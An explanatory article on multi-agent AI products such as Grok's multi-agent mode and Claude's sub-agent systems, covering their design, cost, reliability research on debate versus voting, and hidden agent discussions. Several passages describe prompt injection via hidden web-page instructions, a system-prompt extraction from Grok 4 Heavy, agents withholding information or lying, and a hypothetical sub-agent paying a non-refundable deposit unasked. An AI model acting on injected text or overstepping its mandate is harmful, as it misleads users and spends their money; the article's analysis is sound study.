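# AI products that run several agents at once: deliberation, sub-agents, memory and their safety

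## Products that contain many model instances

Some AI products answer one person's request by running several copies of a language model at once. The copies may discuss the question, split up the work, or start further copies, and the product then returns a single answer. Examples include the multi-agent mode of xAI's Grok models, Anthropic's Claude Research and its programming tool Claude Code, Kimi Agent Swarm from the Chinese company Moonshot, and OpenAI's multi-agent mode for software developers.

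Using several model instances is appealing because a single model has two limits, which the engineer Aaron Baughman describes in IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough*. A single model works through a long task one step at a time, and it can hold only so much text before it starts to lose earlier instructions.

### Terms

A *model instance* is one running copy of a language model. Two people who chat with Claude at the same moment may use two instances of the same weights (the numbers that training produced), and neither instance has access to the other's conversation. The *context window* is the text that an instance can take into account at one time. Companies measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and also bill by the token. If someone pastes in a 300-page manual and asks about page 12, the whole manual, the question and the reply must fit in the window. Eugene Vinitsky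 of New York University told IBM that performance falls as the input grows, so it can decline before the window is full.

An *agent* is a model instance that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with a business-trip expense claim, which a plain chatbot could only explain how to file. Claude reads photos of the receipts and files the expenses, finds that the system has flagged a hotel charge over the nightly cap, and asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

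When several agents work on one request, the *orchestrator* receives it, assigns the work and writes the final answer. Companies also call it the lead, leader, main or root agent. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent creates or directs and that reports back to it. For example, an orchestrator might send a sub-agent to find out how an old program handles passwords. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that the sub-agent returns only its result, so the files it read stay out of the orchestrator's context window.

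A model *spawns* a sub-agent when it decides during a run to create one, without a programmer having fixed that decision in advance. Code that always sends a draft to three reviewers is a workflow, in the terms of Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. If a model reads the draft and starts three reviewers because the draft seems to need them, it has spawned them. The orchestrator, its sub-agents and all their descendants in one run form an *agent tree*. OpenAI names agents by their place in the tree, like file paths. For example, /root/reviewer/tester is an agent created by the reviewer, which works for the root.

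*Deliberation* is an exchange in which several agents see and respond to one another's answers before the product gives a single answer. For example, an agent takes part in deliberation when it recommends a large heat pump, reads another agent's objection that the house is well insulated, and then changes its recommendation. A vote among agents that never read each other's answers is not deliberation.

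In all of these products, one company runs every instance, and the user sees one product and one answer. The company can write the instructions for every agent and keep a record of what each one did. By contrast, when a homeowner's agent asks an installer's booking agent for a quote over a network, the agents have different owners, and neither side can inspect the other's instructions. The instances in a product need not all run on the same model. Claude Code, for example, can hand simple jobs to a cheaper one, according to Anthropic's documentation. The distinction between single-company products and networks of separately owned agents is also becoming less clear. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists a Moonshot research preview called Claw Groups, which coordinates agents from several vendors.

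### One request, three designs

Suppose a homeowner types: "compare five heat pumps for my house".

In a discussion design, four agents each receive the whole question. Each one looks up all five pumps, drafts a comparison, and then reads the other agents' drafts. One draft may use efficiency figures for mild weather and another may use figures for frost, a difference that an agent working alone would not have had the chance to notice. A leader writes up the outcome. xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a product of this kind, with a choice of 4 or 16 agents. The homeowner gets more than one opinion, but each agent still has to do the whole comparison.

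In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimate that if a single agent may take up to *k* steps, *n* agents that debate for *d* rounds need on the order of *d* × *n* × *k* model calls. With ten steps, four agents and three rounds, that is 120 calls instead of 10. The agents can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence, so the answer also takes longer.

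An orchestrator that divides the work would spawn five sub-agents and have each report one pump's price, heat output in cold weather, noise and outdoor unit size. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so forty pages about one pump do not crowd out information about the next. Each sends back half a page, and the orchestrator compares the five reports. Dividing the work also saves the homeowner time. Vinitsky's rule of thumb is that *N* agents can finish up to *N* times as fast as one, provided the task splits cleanly and the coordination works. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that research time fell by up to 90% for complex queries. The system ran three to five sub-agents in parallel and also let each one use several tools at once, so the saving does not come from the extra agents alone.

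The gain depends on how well the orchestrator describes the job. In Anthropic's early versions, when sub-agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. For the heat pumps, an orchestrator that left out the small radiators would get back five careful reports that assume the wrong water temperature. Only one agent looks at each pump, so there is also no second opinion. And an orchestrator that waits for the full set of reports, as Anthropic's did, can't continue until the slowest sub-agent finishes.

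The third design starts the same way, but the sub-agents can create agents of their own. The agent assigned to the quietest pump finds that the noise limit depends on the distance to the neighbour's window, so it creates one agent to look up the rules, one to find installers and one to work out running costs. The system can put more effort into whichever parts of the task turn out to be hard, without anyone having to predict them.

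Nobody knows in advance how many agents such a system will create. If each agent creates three others, down to three levels below the first, the tree holds 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. A fourth level would add 81, for a total of 121. Of the 40 agents, 27 are at the bottom, three hand-overs away from the homeowner's request, and Kim and colleagues point out that each hand-over compresses the wider context into a short message. Anthropic's early agents sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query.

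A limit on how many agents run at once does not limit the total number that run. OpenAI sets the default at three active sub-agents and imposes no fixed limit on depth or on the number created during a run. Under that default, all 39 sub-agents in the example could still run, three at a time. If each needed one turn of equal length, they would take thirteen rounds and cost the same as if they had all run at once.

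Real products mix these designs. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, Anthropic says that a lead agent assigns the work and the other agents also message each other directly.

### What the extra agents buy

Anthropic's engineers found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, found a similar ratio on other tasks, where an orchestrator with sub-agents used 3.85 times as many tokens as one agent (285% more). Agents that debated used 263% more, and a mixture of orchestrator and debate used 515% more. The smallest increase, 58%, came from letting agents work separately and simply joining their outputs.

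Whether extra agents are worth the money depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test, with the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on total steps. On a test of financial analysis, an orchestrator with sub-agents raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every many-agent arrangement did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. The reason is fairly clear from the records of those runs. A lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team had one agent handle the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the only essential work. Averaged over all six tests, the extra agents changed performance by −0.3%.

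Comparing five heat pumps looks more like the financial task, since the facts about one pump do not depend on the facts about another. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is tentative, because it comes from a statistical model that explains only around 37% of the variation in cross-validation, and because the newest systems in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

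Multi-agent systems may outperform single agents mostly because they use more tokens. When Anthropic's engineers analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance, and they attribute the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. The matched budgets in Kim and colleagues' study matter because a comparison that lets the multi-agent system use more tokens than the single agent cannot separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of having several agents.

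### How errors add up

Suppose ten sub-agents each do one part of a job, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With five sub-agents, one for each heat pump, it is 77%. With the 39 sub-agents in the tree above, it is under 14%. For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

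Copies of one model may not make independent errors. Overlapping errors make divided work more reliable, but they make discussion and voting less useful. If ten agents divide a task and each is right 95% of the time, all ten will be right about 60% of the time when their errors are independent, and 95% of the time when they all fail on the same occasions. If three such agents answer the same question and vote, independent errors give a correct majority about 99.3% of the time. If their errors coincide, the majority is right only 95% of the time, and all three agree when they are wrong.

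The 60% figure also depends on nobody catching a mistake along the way. An orchestrator might notice that one pump's noise figure is half that of its rivals and ask again. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work that coordination failures cause, relative to a single agent, at 17.2 times where agents worked separately and 4.4 times where an orchestrator checked their output. These figures don't count wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for many-agent systems as for one agent. Error amplification had no significant effect on performance once the statistical model accounted for the other coordination measures.

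Some errors come from outside the current run. *Persistent memory* is stored text or files that a product reads back into later sessions. If the product notes that the house has small radiators, it can use that fact to answer a question about insulation next spring, but if the note is wrong, it will reuse the mistake. *Prompt injection* is text in a web page, file or message that a model wrongly treats as instructions. A review site might hide an instruction for AI readers to rank one brand first. Gabe Goodhart of IBM sees nothing that prevents a web page from including such a line in its metadata, where a human visitor would never look. When agents divide the work, the sub-agent that read the page may pass on only a paragraph naming the best brand, so the orchestrator never sees the instruction that led to that choice.

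### Three questions

A user, developer or court dealing with one of these products will want to know whether anyone can see what the agents did, whether running several agents makes the results more reliable, and who is responsible for any harm.

Finding out what happened in a run requires a *trace*, a record of what each agent did and with which inputs, tools and results. Zhang defines it as a graph whose points are events (a spawn, a message, a tool call, a returned report) and whose links show which event depended on which. With a trace, an engineer can follow a wrong noise figure in the final comparison back to one sub-agent and one web page. When users complained that agents missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries or failing tools until they added full tracing. The company may hold a trace that the customer never gets.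 By default, xAI returns only the leader's tool calls and final response. Anthropic acknowledges that users no longer see sub-agents' work as a single thread of actions, and it is still exploring how to design oversight for that work.

Reliability has to be measured case by case, against a single agent with a comparable budget, because the arithmetic above can point either way.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign, even when one company is behind every instance. Anthropic describes an agent as four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Different people may control each part. Suppose a homeowner asks for a comparison, the orchestrator asks for local prices, and an agent three levels down the tree pays an installer a non-refundable deposit. That agent may never have received the homeowner's own words.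 Those who might have to bear the loss include the company that runs the model, a developer who built a shopping service on top of it, and the homeowner, who left a bank card connected.

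## Grok's multi-agent mode: several agents discuss, one answers

In the multi-agent mode of xAI's Grok models, several agents discuss the question and a leader agent writes the answer. The customer pays for the whole discussion but can't read it.

The company has changed its name twice in 2026. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceXAI devient SpaceXSI* (2026), and the business became SpaceXAI. On 4 October Elon Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, with SI standing for "super intelligence", according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). The company's documentation of 24 November 2026 uses the new name once and still uses xAI elsewhere.

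### From Grok 4 Heavy to Grok 4.20

The mode began in July 2025 as Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). In *Grok 4* (2025), xAI called the technique "parallel test-time compute", which means spending more computing power on each answer by running several attempts at once. Musk compared it to a study group. In a livestream quoted in Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*, he said that the agents work independently and then compare their work, and that often only one of them finds the solution. He said they choose an answer by comparing notes rather than by majority vote, according to The Batch's *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations*. A majority vote would discard any answer that only one agent had found.

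In xAI's own tests with tools, Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and ordinary Grok 4 scored 38.6%. Heavy also used more computing power per question, so we can't tell from the gap whether the agents' discussion helped. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing safety results or a system card, the report on safety tests that usually comes with a new model (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

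Grok 4.20 brought the idea to cheaper subscriptions. The blog Intelligibberish dates the model's launch to 17 February 2026 in *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* (2026). A promotional post reproduced in LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* advertised four independent agents that "debate each other". A version for developers followed on 9 March, according to the hosting company Vercel. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists the newer Grok 4.6 and 4.7, but xAI still offers developers the multi-agent mode only with Grok 4.20 and still labels it a beta.

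### What happens to a request

xAI recommends 4 agents for focused questions and 16 for complex research. In xAI's own programming kit, a developer simply enters the number. In OpenAI's kit, which also works with Grok, the developer has to use a setting called reasoning effort, where "low" or "medium" gives 4 agents and "high" or "xhigh" gives 16. With most models that setting controls how much one model reasons, so a developer could quadruple the number of agents without meaning to.

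If the developer switches on the relevant tools, the agents can run code and search the web, posts on X and collections of documents. They can also use outside services that support MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They can't call functions in the developer's own program, so an online shop that wanted the agents to check its stock would have to make the stock database available through MCP.

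xAI bills for the tokens that every agent reads and writes, including its reasoning, and for every agent's tool calls. When Grok 4.20 came out, it cost $2 or $6 per million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Suppose the higher rate applies to what the agents write, and each one writes 10,000 tokens. Four agents would then cost 24 cents and sixteen would cost 96 cents, before any charge for reading or for tools.

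### What the customer gets back

If a shopping service sends the homeowner's heat-pump question to four agents, they search and exchange messages on xAI's servers, and the leader writes the comparison. xAI returns the comparison and the leader's own tool calls but withholds the sub-agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

The developer can request the missing material with the use_encrypted_content setting, and xAI then adds it to the response in encrypted form. The shopping service can't read this material but can send it back with the homeowner's next question ("which of these is quietest?"), so that the agents can draw on their earlier discussion.

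Suppose that one sub-agent objected to the winning pump because its noise figure came from a test at low power, and that the leader recommended the pump anyway. The homeowner can't see the objection. They can open any sources the answer cites, but they won't see a page that the sub-agent read and the leader left out. The homeowner also can't find out why the leader overruled the objection. The sub-agent may have misread a table, or the leader may have ignored a good point. The homeowner could ask the leader whether the agents disagreed, but would have no record to check the reply against.

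xAI reports how many tokens and tool calls a request used. For example, a developer who is billed for 30 searches and sees 6 in the response can work out that sub-agents made the other 24, but not what they searched for.

Hidden dissent is more worrying if, as Musk said of Grok 4 Heavy, often only one agent finds the solution. A lone objector will then sometimes be right, and the final answer depends on whether the leader notices. A homeowner who knew the agents had split three to one could at least check the noise figure.

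### Four names and four phases

Many articles describe a fixed set of four agents. In Intelligibberish's version, Grok leads, Harper checks claims against live data, Benjamin tests the logic and Lucas looks for blind spots. None of these names appears in xAI's documentation or its system card. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the names come from independent write-ups and that xAI has not confirmed the roles. The accounts also conflict. In a post on the crypto exchange OKX's website about the 16-agent version, Harper writes stories and Benjamin handles finance.

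The best evidence for the names is *Grok 4.2*, an unofficial page with what appears to be the leader's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. According to that text, Grok leads a team with Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, who get "the same prompt and tools". The agents message each other, and the leader can wait up to 120 seconds at a time for a reply, and 200 seconds in total. If the text is genuine, the names are real but the specialisms probably aren't fixed. xAI says that agents specialise in parts of the research, such as searching or analysing data, but agents with identical instructions could divide the work that way themselves. The page calls for some caution because it also gives 2025 as the release year of a model that came out in February 2026.

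The debate phases have even less support. Intelligibberish's *Grok 4.20 Turns AI Into a Debate Team* (2026) lists four: splitting up the question, analyzing it in parallel, debating and synthesizing. xAI documents only that the agents discuss the query and that the leader combines their findings. It doesn't specify the number of rounds or a rule for settling disagreements, so a developer can't tell whether every agent can read and answer every other agent's view.

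### The 12% to 4.2% claim

Intelligibberish also reports that Grok 4.20 cut hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) from about 12% to 4.2%. Verdent, a software company, repeats the figure as an improvement over a single model. The numbers almost certainly come from an earlier comparison of two single models. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), announced three months before Grok 4.20, compares the hallucination rates of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, both with web search and without extended reasoning. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* gives the rates as 12.09% and 4.22%, and VentureBeat also gives 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast. The drop is 65%, the same percentage that Intelligibberish and Verdent attribute to the four agents.

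To get these rates, xAI split each answer into claims, calculated the percentage that had errors, and averaged those percentages over all answers. For example, if one answer has 1 wrong claim out of 10 and another has 0 out of 40, the rate is 5%, although only 2% of the claims are wrong. The test used real requests for information from Grok's users and did not involve agents checking each other's work.

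Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Grok 4.20 a 78% non-hallucination rate, a record at the time, The Decoder reported. The rate measures how often a model admits that it doesn't know something instead of making up an answer. Grok 4.20 made up an answer about one time in five when it didn't know, which can't be compared with a 4.2% error rate across all claims. The Decoder does not say that the firm tested the multi-agent version, so Tech Jacks Solutions has no good basis for crediting the result to the four agents. No published measurement shows that the multi-agent mode hallucinates less than Grok 4.20 working alone.

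### What xAI did measure

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, does compare the two modes on several safety tests. Lower is better throughout.

| What the test measures | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests in chat | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, when the user tries a jailbreak (a trick to get round the refusal) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Changing an answer after a misleading hint | 0.04 | 0.03 |
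| Answering differently depending on the user's opinion | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Carrying out harmful tasks with tools | 0.30 | not reported |
| Success of prompt injection attacks | 0.33 | not reported |
| Lying under pressure | 0.27 | not reported |

Most of the differences are small, and xAI gives no margins of error. The largest is in confidence, where the multi-agent mode did worse. xAI asked for an answer and a confidence level on each question of Humanity's Last Exam, sorted the responses into ten bands by confidence, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. A model that always claimed to be 80% sure and was right 60% of the time would score 0.20. Both modes did far better than the original Grok 4, which scored 0.58. But the multi-agent mode gives customers a less reliable confidence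 figure than the single agent does, and they can't look at how the agents split instead. The exam's questions are very hard, so the gap may be different for everyday ones.

The missing prompt injection result for the multi-agent mode is important because the agents read the web. A third of the attacks worked against the single agent. The rate for a team of 4 or 16 could be higher, because more agents may read hostile pages, or lower, because the leader might catch a suspicious report. xAI explains only the missing result for the lying test, which requires changes to the system prompt that would interfere with each sub-agent's instructions.

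xAI also warns against using Grok 4.20 for high-risk decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight and validation by an expert. A doctor who checks a multi-agent answer can check its claims and its citations. She can't check whether one of the agents had found a reason to reject it.

### Should the discussion stay hidden?

xAI's stated reason for leaving out the sub-agents' work is that it keeps the response "clean and focused". There is something to this. If sixteen agents each wrote 10,000 tokens, the full record would be about as long as a novel, and much of it would consist of dead ends. Most people who want to buy a heat pump would not read it.

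xAI may encrypt the agents' discussion to make its model harder to copy. A competitor could otherwise train its own model to imitate the agents' reasoning and messages, a technique called distillation. xAI's documentation doesn't give this reason, but it is plausible, and it would explain why developers who ask for the discussion get it in a form that nobody outside the company can read. Tidiness would explain only why the discussion is left out by default. OpenAI also encrypts messages between agents. The protection is only partial, because a competitor can still train on the final answers.

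The argument against hiding the agents' discussion is that outsiders can't diagnose what went wrong. The programmer Simon Willison describes an example in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025). One user had reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its instructions, and another had got it to print what appeared to be those instructions. Willison couldn't tell whether the printed text was genuine or whether Heavy had searched for ordinary Grok 4's instructions and repeated them. He blamed the lack of transparency about how Heavy produces its answers.

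Researchers who have the full record can find faults and fix them. According to The Batch, Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo collected every model and tool output from more than 150 failed runs of open-source multi-agent systems. In some runs, one agent withheld information from another, which someone reading only the final answer would be unlikely to notice. When the researchers improved one system's prompts, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 84.3% to 89%. Grok customers can rewrite their question, but they have no comparable record to learn from.

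xAI could reveal much more without publishing the agents' reasoning. It could return a readable list of the pages that each agent opened, along with each agent's final position in a sentence or two. The homeowner would then learn that one agent had rejected the pump over its noise figure, and could open the page behind the objection. A competitor would get far less to train on than from the full discussion. The list would not explain why the leader overruled the objection, so a customer who needed to know that would still need access to the leader's exchange with that agent.

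## Experiments on whether discussion makes answers more reliable

xAI has not published a test of whether Grok's agents do better by talking to each other than by voting. Researchers have run that test on other models, mostly small ones, and a vote usually does about as well as a discussion and costs less. Discussion has more to offer when the agents know different things, but most models then make poor use of it.

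### Debate among copies

Most of these experiments use multi-agent debate, a procedure from 2023. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave one question to several copies of a ChatGPT model. Each copy first answered alone. The researchers then gave it the others' answers and told it to treat them as additional advice and update its response. The copies could repeat this step for several rounds, and they usually ended up agreeing.

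In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest that held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent made a mistake in its algebra and guessed 225. The second worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which makes 595 gems in total. A vote at this point would have been a tie. After reading the second agent's answer, the first corrected its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595.

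In experiments by Du and colleagues, debate among three agents over two rounds scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. On school maths problems, debate scored 85%, a single agent 77% and a majority vote 81%, but the gap between debate and voting was within the margins of error. Debate also had the advantage of more computation, since it produced at least six answers for every three in the vote. On tests of factual knowledge, the experiments compared debate only with single agents.

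In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. But the agents tended to agree with each other easily, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Debate against a simple vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effect of voting separately from the effect of debate. They had five copies of a model answer each question, recorded what a majority vote would have chosen, and then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds before a final vote. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and seven tests that ranged from arithmetic to medical exam questions.

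Averaged over the seven tests, a single copy of Qwen scored 72%, the best form of debate 74%, and the vote without debate 77%. For Llama the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Two rounds of debate require fifteen answers and the vote requires five, so debate would cost the customer about three times as much, or more once the agents' reading is included, for a slightly worse result.

The Qwen average depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and debate in which every agent read all the others scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. Without that test, the vote and this form of debate both average about 73%. The Llama result is more consistent across tests, because the vote beat every form of debate on five of the seven. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model on two of the tests. The best forms of debate came within a point of the vote, but some others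 scored at least ten points lower than the vote on school maths problems.

Debate did worst when a central agent merged the others' responses in each round. This version is the closest to Grok's design, which has a leader. With both models, it scored lower on average than a single agent. Small models may make poor leaders, so this is weak evidence about Grok.

Choi and colleagues also argue mathematically that debate alone does not raise expected correctness. They treat an agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. Whenever it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball of that answer's colour. If the other agent is also right 60% of the time, the expected share of red balls after reading one answer is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, which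 is still 60%. A debate can move an agent towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The proof assumes that an agent gives every answer it reads the same weight, and that the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is. An agent that could recognise a good argument, which is the reason for having a debate, would break the first assumption. So the proof shows that debate needs agents that can tell better answers from worse ones to be useful. The small models in the experiment mostly couldn't, since the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed from round to round.

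To measure how much better judgement would help, Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the result of a plain vote without debate. A product can't work this way, because someone would already have to know the right answer. Two practical versions, in which agents leaned towards the majority's answer, reached 76% at best, roughly the same as the plain vote.

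### What a vote is worth

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right about 84% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three agents are right (30.9%), exactly four are (36.0%) and all five are (16.8%).

If all five agents copy one answer half the time, the group is right 70% of the time in those cases and 84% in the rest, or about 77% overall. Even a thousand agents that copied as often would be right only about 85% of the time.

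The copying example also shows how a debate can be less accurate than a vote. If a debate leaves each agent's accuracy at 70% but brings all five to the same answer, the group is right 70% of the time. If the product had taken a majority vote on their first answers instead, it would have been right 84% of the time.

Voting can also make answers less reliable. If five agents independently answer a hard yes-or-no question and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

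Statisticians use a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth: n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the copying example r is 0.5. Four agents then count as 1.6 independent ones and sixteen count as about 1.9, and no number of agents can count as more than 2. If Grok's agents had errors that correlated this strongly, a customer who moved from 4 agents to 16 would pay about four times as much for a third of an extra opinion. (The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies by chance, so 1.9 can't go into the majority calculation above.)

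How strongly the agents' errors are correlated depends a lot on the question, as the results for Qwen in *Debate or Vote* show. A single copy was right about 81% of the time on arithmetic and about 82% of the time on a test of common sense. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five copies should be right about 95% of the time on both. The actual vote scored 99% on arithmetic and 83% on common sense. The most likely explanation is that copies that get a sum wrong rarely give the same wrong answer, so two agents with the right total can outvote three that each have a different wrong one. On common sense, the copies probably share a misconception, so a vote of five is little more accurate than a single answer.

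Debate makes the agents more alike. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that three rounds of debate among copies of a model brought limited gains in accuracy and more unanimous wrong answers. On questions where the agents disagreed at the start, the number of effectively independent voters fell as the debate went on. So if all the agents agree on a heat pump, a homeowner should want to know whether they agreed before they read each other's answers. A product could record the first answers and report how far they agreed, which would require almost no extra resources.

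### When debate beats voting

The 2026 experiments mostly confirm that debate adds little among copies of one model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) finds that debate beats voting only slightly on average, because it corrects only slightly more answers than it spoils. A product could gain more if it knew in advance which questions to debate. However, a selector that saw only three initial votes could identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where it would help.

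Some of debate's apparent benefit comes from giving each agent a second try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with private revision, in which each agent revises its answer without seeing the others'. Both beat a single attempt. On hard maths problems, Llama 3.1-8B scored 39.3% with debate and 41.0% with private revision, a difference that could be due to chance. On hard exam questions, private revision did at least as well as debate for all three models in the study.

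But there are exceptions, and they fit the theory quite well. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports a lasting gain over voting for Qwen3-4B, a newer small model. It also reports a gain for agents made by slightly altering one model's weights, so that they were no longer exact copies. The gain tended to be larger where some agent had often proposed the right answer without winning the vote. This suggests that debate works mostly by picking out a good answer that an agent has already proposed. Du and colleagues' cases in which every agent started out wrong are probably not typical.

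That leaves two ways to improve a debate: make sure that some agent proposes the right answer, and help the others recognise it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that more varied starting answers raise the chance of success, even if the debate itself is neutral. It also shows that debate drifts towards the truth if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models trained to criticise what they read, provided that the training makes their criticism favour the truth.

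These proofs don't contradict Choi and colleagues, because they change the assumptions. The same is true of a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents alongside the martingale result. The maker of a real product would have to measure whether it meets the assumptions. It helps if the agents can check disputed facts. For example, if two agents disagree about a heat pump's noise, one of them can open the manufacturer's data sheet. The group then needs only one agent to raise the doubt, and no agent has to be persuaded by rhetoric.

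Giving copies different roles is an easier way to get variety, but the results are mixed. Choi and colleagues gave one group of Qwen agents roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On maths problems, voting still scored higher than the best debate, at 94% against 89%. On medical questions, where the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, the best debate scored 84% and voting scored 82%.

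Much of what people ask these products for can't be decided by a vote. Five written comparisons of heat pumps will all differ, so there are no matching answers to count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the martingale proof doesn't apply to open-ended writing, because the agents aren't choosing from a fixed list of answers. Debate could then improve the writing, but it isn't guaranteed to. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of news articles, the standard scores for overlap with a reference summary barely changed from round to round.

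### When the agents know different things

In the experiments so far, every agent saw the same question and had no private evidence. Agents that search the web separately will find different facts. Discussion then has a clear purpose, because agents can use it to combine those facts, which a vote on their conclusions can't do.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests this with a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option. Each agent also has facts that the others don't, and combining these would show the group which option is right. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

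To see why this is hard, suppose all four agents are told that heat pump A is cheaper, smaller and easier to get. One agent is also told that A loses much of its output in frost, and another that the nearest engineer who services it is 200 miles away. Each agent starts with a reason to choose A and soon sees the other three choose it too. The agent with the fact about frost has to give it more weight than the apparent consensus, and the others have to change their answers because of information that only one of them was given.

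Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so chance can't explain a gap this large. When a single agent had all the facts, it was right nearly every time. This shows that the models could weigh the evidence, and that the groups failed because their members didn't share it or didn't act on it once it was shared.

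Discussion may account for some of the weaker groups' 17% to 36% correct answers, because the task is built so that a vote at the start would tend to go to the wrong option. Bringing the facts to one agent is a better alternative to discussion than an early vote. An orchestrator that asks each sub-agent for everything it found, instead of a recommendation, comes close to the single agent that had all the facts. This only works if the facts fit into one context window and the sub-agents don't leave out the one that matters.

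Anthropic ran a second experiment on the opposite problem, trusting the wrong source. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had reported. The scouts followed scripts, so the experiment measured one listener's judgement, not how a group behaves.

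Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the dishonest scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with a policy that averages all the reports and with one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. The newer models came closer to the accuracy a listener could achieve if it knew which scout was lying.

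Anthropic points out that an agent that trusts everyone more will do better on the hidden profile and worse with the lying scout. An agent would pass both tests if it distinguished new facts from disputes over what others have already seen. In the hidden profile, the lone agent adds a fact that nobody else has looked at, whereas the lying scout disputes something that other scouts have seen for themselves. If one agent objects to a heat pump because of a new fact, the leader should send someone to check it. The leader can discount the objection if two other agents have already checked the claim and found it false.

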